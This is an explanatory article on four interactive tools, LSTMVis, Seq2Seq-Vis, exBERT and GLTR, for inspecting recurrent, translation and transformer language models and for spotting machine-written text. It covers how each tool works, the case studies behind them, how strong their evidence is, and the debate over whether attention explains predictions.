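# LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, exBERT and GLTR: visual tools for inspecting language models and spotting machine-written text

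## What the four tools do and who made them

LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, exBERT and GLTR are interactive visualisation tools for language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to the next or missing word of a text. Hendrik Strobelt, Sebastian Gehrmann and changing groups of colleagues at Harvard, IBM Research and elsewhere released them between 2016 and 2020, all with open source code. The first three help people who build or study models see what a model has learned or where it went wrong. GLTR colours the words of a text according to how well a language model predicts them, to help readers judge whether a machine wrote it.

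### Which tool for which question

LSTMVis suits someone who has trained a recurrent network, a model that processes a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers from each word to the next. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) wanted to know what those numbers respond to. They divided potential users into architects, who design new networks; trainers, who apply known designs to data from their own field; and end users, who only run the finished model. The first version was for architects, but feedback on it persuaded the team to support trainers too. The tool needs only a sequence of number lists, so it also works on networks that process DNA or guitar chords.

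Seq2Seq-Vis is meant to help developers find out which of a translation model's five processing stages caused a wrong translation. As an example of the harm such mistakes can do, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) cite a system that turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. With older rule-based systems, an engineer could find the rule that had misfired, see which examples had motivated it, and try out alternatives. Neural networks contain no such rules, so Seq2Seq-Vis tries to offer something comparable. It lets the engineer change an intermediate step and run the translation again, which requires a live connection to the model.

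exBERT does a related job for transformers, the family of models to which BERT and GPT-2 belong. A researcher uses it to find out what the parts of a transformer encode, for instance whether some part of BERT has learned to connect a preposition with its object.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) designed GLTR to help non-experts spot machine-written text, such as fake public comments, false articles and misleading reviews, using a method they could understand. The tool doesn't check whether a text is true, so an accurate match report generated by a newspaper's software should still look machine-written, while a lie typed by a person should not.

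| Tool | Year | Kind of model | Intended user | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis | 2016 | Recurrent network | People who design or train networks | Passages that activate the same numbers in the network |
| Seq2Seq-Vis | 2018 | Translation or summarisation model | Model developers | The stages of one translation, with similar training sentences |
| GLTR | 2019 | GPT-2 or BERT, as a measuring instrument | Readers without technical training | The text, coloured by predictability |
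| exBERT | 2019 (final paper 2020) | Transformer such as BERT or GPT-2 | Researchers | Links between words, and similar words with their grammatical labels |

### The people and the laboratories

Strobelt, Gehrmann, Hanspeter Pfister and Alexander Rush, all of Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, created LSTMVis. They put the code online in June 2016, before publishing the paper, so they could revise the design in response to users. Strobelt, whose doctorate was on visualising large document collections, worked at Harvard from 2014 and moved to IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2017, according to Möbius's interview for Dresden's technical university, *Found his calling* (2026).

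The later papers list the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab because of that move, and Strobelt is the only author with that affiliation on Seq2Seq-Vis and GLTR. Strobelt and Gehrmann contributed equally to Seq2Seq-Vis, according to a note in the paper. Gehrmann and Rush were in Harvard's language-processing group, Pfister and Michael Behrisch were in its visual computing group, and Adam Perer was at Carnegie Mellon University. Gehrmann is first author of GLTR, with Strobelt and Rush as co-authors. The first author of exBERT is Benjamin Hoover, a research engineer who had joined IBM Research in September 2018. His co-authors are Strobelt and Gehrmann, who was still at Harvard. Only Strobelt and Gehrmann worked on all four tools.

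Hendrik Strobelt, Hoover and Gehrmann also worked with Arvind Satyanarayan on another tool, LMdiff (2021), which compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. The paper is listed on Strobelt's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers.

IBM funded the 2017 launch of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint laboratory on MIT's campus, according to IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*. On 29 April 2026, the partners announced a new name, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, and a wider programme that includes quantum computing, in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). Strobelt, a senior research scientist at IBM, was the lab's explainability lead when Möbius conducted the interview, a month before the name change. In the interview, Strobelt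 described work that includes breaking up tasks for large models into smaller programs that run on a laptop, and a project with the Charité hospital in Berlin to extract information from doctors' notes about cancer treatment.

### From a context to a prediction

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens it has received so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020), GPT-2 receives "The man visited the nurse and told" and gives "her" a probability of 90% and "him" 6%. To write text, a program picks one token by some rule, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

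In this list, "her" has rank 1 and "him" has rank 2. The list's entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, is low because nearly all the probability is on one token. It would be much higher if twenty tokens were about equally likely.

GLTR uses only these probabilities. It runs a detection model over a finished text and records where each token falls in the model's predictions for that position. The detection model can be different from the one that wrote the text. Gehrmann and colleagues assume that text generators mostly choose tokens they rank among the most likely, that human writers choose less likely tokens more often, and that this difference will show up in another large language model's predictions.

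The other three tools go further back, to the numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. In a recurrent network the central one of these is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every token. In the notation of the LSTMVis paper:

$$h_t \leftarrow \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

$$p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers that stands for the current word, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before. $W$ and $b$ are further numbers that the network acquires in training, and the softmax function turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In a one-layer network, everything the prediction can use about earlier words has to pass through $h_t$, so this is the obvious place to look for what the network has learned. Strobelt and colleagues' network for English newspaper text had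 two layers and 650 units, a unit being a single number in the list. (Their paper calls each of these single numbers a "hidden state" as well, which takes some getting used to.)

The "LSTM" in LSTMVis stands for long short-term memory, a recurrent design that is better than simpler recurrent networks at learning connections between distant words. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, the hidden state and the "cell state". LSTMVis can display either, and the team found the cell states easier to work with.

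A typical translation model of the time joined two networks of this kind. The encoder turns the source sentence into one list of numbers per word, and each list also reflects the words before and after. The decoder produces the translation from left to right, and its state, also a list of numbers, depends on the words it has already produced. Attention connects the two networks. For each position in the translation, the model takes the dot product of the decoder's state with each of the encoder's lists, which is large when the two point in similar directions, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The weights determine how much each source word contributes to the prediction of the next target word. Matching words by content matters because word order differs between languages. The fourth word of a French sentence often corresponds to the fourth word of its Spanish translation,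 but corresponding words in English and Chinese can be far apart.

Taking the most probable word every time can still lead to a bad sentence. For example, a model might choose "an" when every good continuation begins with a consonant. Translation systems therefore use beam search, which builds the output word by word and keeps a few of the most probable partial outputs at each step. Seq2Seq-Vis shows the five stages of translation: encoder, decoder, attention, prediction and search.

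Transformers apply attention within a single text. Each token receives weights over the tokens of its own sequence, and many such calculations, the attention heads, run in parallel in every layer. Hoover and colleagues write one head as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big((Y W_q)(Y W_k)^\top\big), \qquad h = A\,(Y W_v)$$

where $Y$ has one row of numbers for each token and the three matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ come out of training. (The standard formula also contains a scaling constant.) Row $i$ of $A$ shows how much token $i$ draws on each of the others. The layer then joins the results of all its heads and transforms them into a new list of numbers for each token. This is the token's embedding at that layer, and it is the input to the next. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 heads to examine. The label "head 5-3" means head 3 of layer 5.

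BERT and GPT-2 use different context to predict a token. In BERT's training, a marker replaces random tokens, and the model predicts the missing ones from the words on both sides. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token using only the tokens to its left. The full sentence in the nurse example is "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients." When GPT-2 predicts the word after "told", it can't use the rest of the sentence. If a user masks "him" and gives the sentence to BERT, the model can also use "his patients", which is a fairly good clue to the missing word. The two models' probabilities for the same word are therefore based on different information, which matters for GLTR because it offers both as detection models.

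### Finding out what the numbers mean

A hidden state is a list of several hundred unlabeled numbers. Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in text models rarely had a recognizable meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. Single units were more informative in a network they had trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, where one unit could switch on at the start of a familiar chord progression and stay on until it resolved. They think this is because such music has a more regular long-term structure.

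The order of the units doesn't help either, because the model doesn't use it. Earlier work displayed hidden states as coloured grids, which draw the eye to meaningless patterns between neighbouring rows. The team also tried starting from an overview of the whole dataset, with summary statistics and two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, but saw few interpretable patterns.

LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis and exBERT all use a search instead of an overview. Someone first runs the model over a large collection of text and stores the model's internal numbers for every position. The user then picks a word or phrase, and the tool finds the places where the numbers were most similar and shows those passages as ordinary text. The user reads the passages and works out what they share, without having to interpret the numbers.

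In one example from the Seq2Seq-Vis paper, a model translates a sentence about the tool itself from English into German. The attention weights link the word "seq2seq" to the right place in the translation, so the attention stage is working. But the nearest neighbours of "seq2seq" in the encoder are other words missing from the model's dictionary, so the encoder is, in effect, treating it as an unknown word. The list of neighbours makes this easy to see, while it would be very hard to find in the numbers directly.

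The tools measure similarity in different ways. LSTMVis compares which units exceed a threshold that the user sets. Seq2Seq-Vis looks for the closest lists of numbers among those it has stored for 50,000 training sentences. Hoover and colleagues credit the two earlier tools for the idea behind exBERT's search, which retrieves the 50 tokens with the most similar embeddings from a text with grammatical labels, such as *The Wizard of Oz*, and counts the labels. Neighbours from the training data can expose a fault in that data, which neighbours from a separate text cannot do. Counting labels is quicker than reading fifty sentences, but it can only reveal categories that somebody has labelled. Hoover and colleagues wanted to search for pronouns that refer back to a person, but their corpus lacked the necessary annotation.

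The feature that the neighbours share may also differ from the one the model uses. If most of the 50 matches are verbs, the model may be representing "verb" or something that often goes along with verbs, such as a preceding "to". Strobelt and colleagues write that LSTMVis cannot confirm or refute a hypothesis and is meant to supply clues for further analysis. Hoover and colleagues add that a few neighbours of one token may not be typical of how an embedding or a head behaves in general, and they recommend larger-scale statistical tests as the next step.

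## Inspecting recurrent and translation models with LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

### Selecting and matching in LSTMVis

LSTMVis draws one line per unit above a running text, and the height of the line at each word shows the unit's value there. Strobelt and colleagues first tried the coloured grids of earlier work, but abandoned them because they suggested patterns between neighbouring rows, became unwieldy as the number of units grew, and showed values as colours, which people read less accurately than positions. The line plot is also hard to take in as a whole above about 500 units, and the team's own newspaper model had 650. They tried thinning out the lines automatically, but the results were harder to interpret without a direct connection to the data, so they left the filtering to the user.

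The user starts by dragging across a phrase and setting a threshold. A unit counts as "on" for the phrase if its value is at or above the threshold at every word. In the team's example, "a little prince", raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units on. The user can also require the units to be off just before the phrase (at "of") or just after it (at the full stop). This removes units that are also on outside the phrase, for instance because they respond to the whole sentence.

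LSTMVis then looks for other passages that would have produced a similar set of units. Call the selected set $S_1$, the threshold $\ell$, and the value of unit $c$ at word $t$ $h_{t,c}$. For a candidate passage running from word $a$ to word $b$, the tool collects

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

and sorts the candidates by the size of the overlap, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. If two candidates tie, the one with the smaller union $|S_1 \cup S_2|$ comes first, because it has fewer extra units switched on. The length of the passage, $b-a$, is a further tie-break, though Strobelt and colleagues don't specify whether longer or shorter wins. If the user has required units to be off just before the phrase, the same condition applies to every candidate. Since a collection can exceed a million words, the tool scores only passages in which some minimum number of the selected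 units are on.

Here is an invented case with five units, a threshold of 0.3 and the selected phrase "old houses".

| Unit | Word before | "old" | "houses" | On for the phrase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | No |
| 5 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | No |

So $S_1$ is {1, 2, 3}. Suppose units {1, 2, 3} are on throughout "new cars", {1, 2, 3, 5} throughout "tall trees", and {1, 2, 4} throughout "ran home". The first two phrases each share three units with $S_1$, but "new cars" ranks first because its union with $S_1$ has three members, while that of "tall trees" has four. "Ran home" comes last because it shares only two units with $S_1$.

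Now suppose the user requires units to be off at the preceding word. Unit 2 drops out of the selection, leaving {1, 3}. If unit 3 was already on before "new cars", and unit 2 before "tall trees", their sets shrink to {1, 2} and {1, 3, 5}. "Tall trees" now shares two units with the selection and moves to the top of the list. Changing one setting can therefore change the list, and perhaps the user's idea of what the units represent.

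The rule also can't find features that the network encodes as negative values. Unit 5 is strongly negative throughout the phrase, which may well carry information, but the rule treats it like a unit close to zero.

The tool lists the top 50 matches, one per row, and can colour each word by an annotation such as its part of speech. If many rows show the colours for article, adjective and noun, the user can spot the pattern before reading the phrases. After people who tried the online version asked for it, the team also let users add rows of annotations below the main text.

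### Brackets, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tested LSTMVis on a problem with a known answer, since earlier research had shown that recurrent networks can learn to count brackets. They trained a network with two layers of 300 units on an artificial language of brackets and digits, in which each digit gives the current nesting depth and the depth never exceeds four. Many units changed value at the brackets. When the team selected an opening bracket followed by a 4, several units appeared to mark the fourth level, and LSTMVis matched the selection to other stretches of various lengths at that level.

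The newspaper model was a harder test. It learned to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles, without seeing the annotations. The team selected "a very marked improvement", with the units turning off at the last word. All the matches they show are noun phrases, beginning with different words. When they selected from "has invited" onwards, most of the matches were the beginnings of verb phrases.

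To follow this up outside the tool, the team computed the set of "on" units for every multi-word noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the collection. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which projects long lists of numbers onto the few directions in which they vary most. In the plot, noun phrases and verb phrases form largely separate clusters. This is much better evidence than a list of 50 matches, because it covers all the phrases rather than only those similar to one chosen example. But it doesn't show what separates them. Noun phrases often start with "the" or "a" and verb phrases with "has" or "will", and the team didn't test how much of the separation those words alone would explain. They also didn't test whether the network uses the distinction when it predicts.

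In the model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, a single unit sometimes tracked a chord progression. One stayed active through variants of the four-chord progression of "Don't Stop Believin'", another through the standard 1950s progression, and a third through the opening of Pachelbel's Canon.

The closest thing to a practical success came from a genomics researcher who contacted the team after the release. The researcher had trained a network on a sequence of 2.3 billion DNA base pairs to predict where proteins bind. LSTMVis showed that one layer used very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned component. Both observations influenced the design of later experiments, although the team gives no figures for any improvement.

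Two other groups published their own uses of LSTMVis. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* (2016), Evermann, Rehse and Fettke trained recurrent networks to predict the next event in business records, including 13,087 loan applications to a Dutch financial institution. A two-dimensional map of the network's representations showed no obvious clusters. In LSTMVis, they selected the event "declined" followed by the end of the case, and found a unit that seemed to mark the end of declined applications. The unit showed the same pattern in some cases where another event came between them, so it wasn't simply responding to the two appearing side by side.

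In *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Fella and Liao (2018) used the tool on 1,010 website privacy policies. They selected "as needed" and got phrases such as "as reasonably practicable" and "as described below". From such results, they inferred that a complete list of vague terms may be impossible to write. But they picked the similar phrases in their published table by hand and acknowledge that some of the tool's other matches had little to do with the selection, so the table makes the tool look more precise than it is.

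### The lost word "dunkel"

LSTMVis only lets a user look at a network, while Seq2Seq-Vis also lets the user change what the model does. In the main example from the Seq2Seq-Vis paper, Strobelt and colleagues trained a German-to-English model on a small dataset and gave it the sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird." A correct translation is "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets," but the model produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets." It left out "dunkel" (dark), and the tool lets the user check each of the five stages for the cause.

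The first component to check is the encoder. Seq2Seq-Vis finds the 20 stored training positions whose encoder states are closest to the one for "dunkel". Most are occurrences of "dunkel" or a variant of it, used in a similar way. A few are odd, such as "db", and might be worth cleaning out of the training data, but the encoder seems to represent the word correctly.

For the decoder, the user looks at the states after "gets" and "streets", which lie close together and share neighbours. To see which words come next, the user shifts the highlighting in the neighbouring training sentences one word to the right, and finds "dark", "darker" and "darkness". So "dark" would be a normal continuation from the decoder's state.

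The attention display connects source and target words with lines whose thickness represents the attention weight. After "gets", the thickest line leads to "dunkel", the correct source word, so the error must come from one of the last two stages, prediction or beam search. The list of predictions for the next position ranks "to" first, with "dark" only slightly less probable. Beam search should correct such a small mistake, but "dark" does not appear in the tool's tree of the partial translations kept at each step.

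The user then clicks "dark" in the list of predictions. This forces the translation to begin with "The longest journey begins, when it gets dark". The ordinary search continues from there, and the model finishes the sentence correctly.

Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause was a beam that was too narrow. The evidence for a search error comes from the tree and the near-tie. Forcing the word shows only that the model can complete the sentence once someone supplies the missing word, which it might also have done if the fault had been in the attention or the prediction. The team write that a wider beam would "probably" have made the model consider "dark", but they don't report running one.

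It would have been an easy test, and its result isn't obvious. Since "to" and "dark" were so close, a slightly wider beam would quite likely have kept "dark". But the finished sentence would then have needed a higher total probability than the wrong one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes search errors, in which the program misses the translation that the model scores highest, from model errors, in which the model scores a worse translation higher. If this model gave the wrong sentence the higher total, that was a model error, which no beam width would reliably fix.

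Research on other translation models gives some reason for caution. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that is guaranteed to find a model's highest-scoring translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. In a test on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German transformer, beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences when it kept 10 partial translations, and for 53.6% when it kept 100. The highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences with the transformer and 47.7% with an LSTM model.

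So most of these search errors did no harm, and many prevented a much worse result. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) reports a lower rate of search errors for German-to-English, about 20%, which also persisted with very large beams. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), production systems still typically keep 4 to 10 partial translations, because widening the beam beyond a certain point often makes translations worse. Even if a wider beam would have recovered "dark", a developer couldn't assume that it would improve the system overall.

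*Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter account of the same case and groups bad predictions and failed searches together as "decoding errors". The evidence supports that broader diagnosis well, because the encoder, decoder and attention all look sound and something went wrong between the predictions and the final choice.

### Changing the model's intermediate steps

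Forcing a word is useful even when nothing has gone wrong. Strobelt and colleagues gave a summarization model a news sentence about a Russian minister's call for a joint front against terrorism. By choosing different words from the list of predictions, they got summaries of five to 13 words. When they replaced "for" with "on", the model added "world leaders", which kept the sentence grammatical. The other options were also fairly probable, so the summary a reader would normally see was one of several the model could easily have produced.

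A user can also edit the attention weights. In the paper's example, a model that converts dates into a standard format divides its attention between an 8 and a 9 when it writes the end of a year. The user selects the output digit, clicks on the input digit that should get more weight, and applies the change. The tool then replaces the model's weights at that position and shows the new output. If the output changes, the user knows that the weights affect it at that position, which the thickness of the attention lines doesn't show.

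Date conversion is also a good check on the displays because the right answer is always known. When Strobelt and colleagues compared "March 21, 2000" with "May 21, 2000", the attention for the month fell on "r" and "c" in March and on "y" in May, the letters that distinguish the two words. After "Ma", the nearest neighbours were split almost equally between examples of March and May, as they should be, since both words begin with those letters.

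In another case, an under-trained translation model wrote "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". The plot of its decoder states looped back to almost the same place after each repetition. Forcing a different next word gets the model out of the loop, but only in that sentence. The team offers this as a short-term fix and leaves the general problem to further research.

### How good the evidence is

All of these are case studies, and neither team ran a controlled test of whether people find errors faster or more accurately with the tool than without it. This was normal for the field. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, including those on LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis. All 52 relied on case studies, eight measured how well users performed, and 19 described what happened to a model after someone acted on an insight. They compare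 a successful case study to an existence proof, since it shows that a tool can help at least once. To show that a tool helps on average, they write, researchers need many cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it.

They also point out that authors rarely describe how they chose their examples. They single out the LSTMVis paper as an exception, since its authors mention exploring many models and datasets before choosing which to present. The team deserves credit for saying so, but readers still see the cases that worked, with no count of those that didn't. Similarly, the "dunkel" example shows what a successful diagnosis looks like, but not how often a developer would reach one.

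The teams' usage figures measure interest more than usefulness. The LSTMVis site had about 5,600 users in its first week, nearly half of them from social media, where the team had advertised it. After 300 days it had recorded about 19,500 page views. Only 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. By then around 400 people had starred the code on GitHub, and over 95 had made their own copy. Seq2Seq-Vis had more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars two months after its release. These figures may miss people who ran either tool on their own computers, but the published uses by Evermann and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are more informative than page views.

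Seq2Seq-Vis was also harder to adopt than LSTMVis. It needs a live connection to the model, and the team built it on a modified version of one translation toolkit, OpenNMT. They planned to make it OpenNMT's standard visualisation. Users most often requested support for other software. When Ben Dickson interviewed Strobelt for VentureBeat in 2018, IBM was still discussing how it might use the tool internally.

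### After the move to transformers

Both tools date from a time when recurrent networks were standard for text, and the change to transformers affected them differently. LSTMVis can in principle display any sequence of vectors, including a transformer's embeddings. But its selection method assumes that a unit which stays on over several words is carrying information forward. A recurrent network has to do this to remember an open bracket, while a transformer can use attention to retrieve the bracket directly from its earlier position, so there is less reason to expect any of its units to stay on in between. The base version of BERT also has 768 numbers per token, well above the 500 at which the plot becomes difficult to read.

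The idea of searching for similar states survived the change better than the plot did, and exBERT applies it to transformers.

Seq2Seq-Vis was less tied to recurrent networks than LSTMVis. Strobelt and colleagues described its approach as suitable for transformer encoders, and a transformer that translates also produces predictions and can use beam search. The attention display fits transformers worst, because it assumes one set of weights for each output word, while a transformer has many attention heads in every layer. Models such as GPT-2 also have no separate encoder, so one of the tool's five stages does not apply to them.

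Later tools adopted the search tree in particular. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) uses such trees to investigate how language models respond to prompts, and describes two other systems from 2022. One, by Munz and colleagues, extends the correction of single translations to whole collections of documents and works with both LSTMs and transformers. The other is GenNI, by Strobelt and colleagues. Seq2Seq-Vis had offered the tree for debugging, but GenNI lets users set constraints on the tree to guide what the model writes.

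## Inspecting transformers with exBERT

### From a sentence to two histograms

exBERT combines a display of a transformer's attention with the kind of nearest-neighbour search that LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis introduced. The user types a sentence and chooses a layer and one or more of its heads. The tool prints the tokens in two columns and draws curved lines from each token on the left to the tokens it draws on, on the right. It needs two columns because attention has a direction: "escape" may draw heavily on "to" while "to" draws mostly on something else. Pointing at a token hides all the lines except its own and brings up the model's most probable predictions.

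Next, the user selects a token, perhaps after masking it, and searches a grammatically labelled text that the same model has already processed. exBERT compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match and ignores their magnitudes. It shows the 50 closest tokens in their original sentences, along with two histograms. The first counts the grammatical labels of the matches, and the second counts the labels of the tokens that receive the most attention from each match. If the first contains mostly verbs and the second mostly auxiliaries, the user might hypothesize that the selected heads link verbs to auxiliaries.

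An embedding mixes the results of all the heads in a layer, so a search with it can't isolate one head. Hoover and colleagues therefore added a second search that uses the heads' outputs before the layer mixes them. For each token, the tool scales the output of every head $i$ to length one (written $\tilde h^{(l,i)}$) and joins the results into a "context embedding" for layer $l$:

$$C^{(l)} = \mathrm{Concat}\big(\tilde h^{(l,1)},\dots,\tilde h^{(l,n)}\big)$$

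If the user selects only heads 3 and 8, exBERT sets the other heads' numbers in the query to zero, so those heads add nothing to the similarity score. Because each head's output has length one, the two selected heads count equally.

The display works slightly differently for GPT-2. Its attention lines can't reach later tokens, and the histogram counts the labels of the token after each match, whereas for BERT it counts those of the matched token.

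Both models also use special markers, which exBERT can hide. BERT adds one at the start of the input and a separator at the end of each text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separators, compared with about 1/64 if it were spread evenly. They suspect that a head attends to the separators when its usual function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, for instance, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator. Their measurements also suggest that, from layer 5 on, changing the attention to the separators would barely affect BERT's output.

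When exBERT hides the markers, it rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. This brings out faint patterns, but it can also make them look more important than they are. If 90% of a token's attention goes to a separator, a weight of 5% becomes 50% on the screen.

### The masked word "escape"

Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and followed its embedding through BERT's 12 layers. At layer 1, the embedding contained no meaningful grammatical information. Its nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and determiners such as "the", and the masked token attended mostly to itself. At layer 6, the neighbours still did not indicate that the masked word was a verb, but by layer 9 they clearly did.

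Searching by context embedding revealed the verb pattern considerably earlier. This is probably because each layer adds the heads' results to what the embedding already contains, so new information may need several layers to dominate it.

The exact layer is uncertain. In the October 2019 preprint by Hoover and colleagues, which numbers layers from 0, the embedding already looks like a verb at layer 6. The preprint lists some of BERT's final predictions for the gap, including "pass", "see" and "hear". BERT was therefore predicting a verb, but not necessarily "escape".

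### Grammatical patterns in single heads

At head 5-3, the masked "escape" attended to the auxiliary "to", and the search returned verbs that mostly attended to auxiliaries too. Head 7-5 connected prepositions with their objects, and a search for "in" across part of Wikipedia found many more examples. At head 5-5, "she" and "her" both attended strongly to "Kim". The labels didn't cover such references, but the matches suggested that the head links pronouns to names rather than to words such as "woman" or "mother".

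Hoover and colleagues present these examples as a replication of work by Clark and colleagues, who had tested all 144 heads on annotated text. For each word, Clark and colleagues checked whether the other word that received the most attention was the grammatically correct partner. They compared the results with simple rules, such as always choosing the next word, or the nearest mention with the same main word.

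| Relation | Head in the exBERT paper | Best head in Clark and colleagues' test | Accuracy of best head | Accuracy of simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary and verb | 5-3 | 4-10 | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| Preposition and object | 7-5 | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Mentions of the same person or thing | 5-5 | 5-4 | 65% | 52% |

None of the head numbers match, so exBERT reproduced the general finding that some heads specialise, but not in the same heads. For auxiliaries, the direction of attention may explain part of the difference, because the auxiliary attends to the verb in Clark and colleagues' best head, while the verb attends to the auxiliary in the exBERT example.

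The simple rules also provide a baseline, which exBERT's histograms lack. Since an auxiliary often comes right before its verb, a head that only tracked position could produce a convincing histogram of auxiliaries. A user can sometimes detect this by checking how far each word is from the word it attends to most. In the preprint, all 50 matches for head 2-0 gave their greatest attention to the following word.

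The search can also correct a first impression. Some heads in GPT-2's early layers seemed to detect auxiliaries, but their matches included "to" as a preposition. Hoover and colleagues concluded that these heads mainly responded to the word "to", whatever its role. But establishing what a head does in general requires a statistical test like that of Clark and colleagues.

### "Nurse", "doctor" and the dispute over attention

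Hoover and colleagues also looked for gender bias in GPT-2. When they replaced "nurse" with "doctor" in the sentence about the man's visit, the probability of "him" rose from 6% to 68% and the probability of "her" fell from 90% to 18%. But the attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences, so they didn't explain what had changed the prediction.

The formula for a head, $h = A\,(Y W_v)$, suggests why. The attention weights in $A$ determine how much each token contributes, but what it contributes comes from $Y W_v$, which is different for "nurse" and "doctor". So a head can give the two words the same weight and still pass on different information.

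Researchers were already arguing about whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that it mostly doesn't. They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers representing each word, and often found no correlation. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and could often get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if many sets of weights lead to the same prediction, the original set can't be a faithful explanation of it.

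In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text, although a model learns its attention together with its other parts. The average film review in one of the datasets had 179 tokens, and the model only had to produce one number from them, so many combinations of weights worked, as would be expected. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

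Their experiments partly supported both sides. When they forced all the weights to be equal, performance on two news datasets barely fell, so those datasets were poor tests of attention. On four other datasets, they trained complete models that made similar predictions to the originals but had quite different attention weights. They then tested each set of weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, the original weights led to an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, against 0.700 for the alternative weights and 0.863 for equal ones. The original weights had evidently captured useful information about which words matter. On medical records about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

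Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on which kind of explanation someone wants. They say attention can offer a plausible account of a prediction, but researchers shouldn't assume it is faithful to how the model reached it. Their experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer. BERT has 144 heads, and later layers transform what the earlier ones produce, so the path from one attention weight to a prediction is even less direct.

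Hoover and colleagues cite both papers as a reason for adding the corpus search. The search addresses a weakness of the lines, which only show where a head gets its information, because the neighbours suggest what that information is. But it doesn't show whether the prediction depends on that information. To find out, a researcher would have to change the head's output and see whether the prediction changes. exBERT lets users mask words, but has no equivalent of the attention editing in Seq2Seq-Vis.

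The argument continued after exBERT. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, describes attempts to improve attention-based explanations, such as including the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. It also cites researchers who ask why anyone should rely on attention when other methods measure the importance of input words more directly. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some later work argues that the answer depends heavily on the task.

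### The code and the team's later tools

exBERT's attention display works without much preparation, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has offered it on the pages of selected models. The corpus search is much harder to set up. According to the code page by Hoover and colleagues, it requires substantial preprocessing, can take up many gigabytes and only supports English. Searching by head also requires changes to the model's own code. The easiest version to use is therefore the attention display alone, without the search that was supposed to make it safer to interpret.

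The code page still labels the tool version 0.9. The Hugging Face page for the demo by Hoover and colleagues lists it as running, with 134 likes, and shows that its code was last changed almost two years earlier.

The team's next tool, *LMdiff* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021), compares two models' predictions instead of their internal states. It colours each token of a text according to which model gives it a higher probability or a better rank. It can also scan a collection of texts for the passages on which the models differ most, so users don't have to think of a revealing sentence themselves. In one common-sense question, GPT-2 ranked the correct answer third, while DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, ranked it 466th.

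The LMdiff team expected a German GPT-2 with extra training on Goethe's *Faust* to predict other old literature better than the original model, but the original consistently did better. They offer several possible reasons and, as with exBERT, recommend statistical tests before drawing general conclusions. LMdiff can only compare models that share a vocabulary and split text into tokens the same way.

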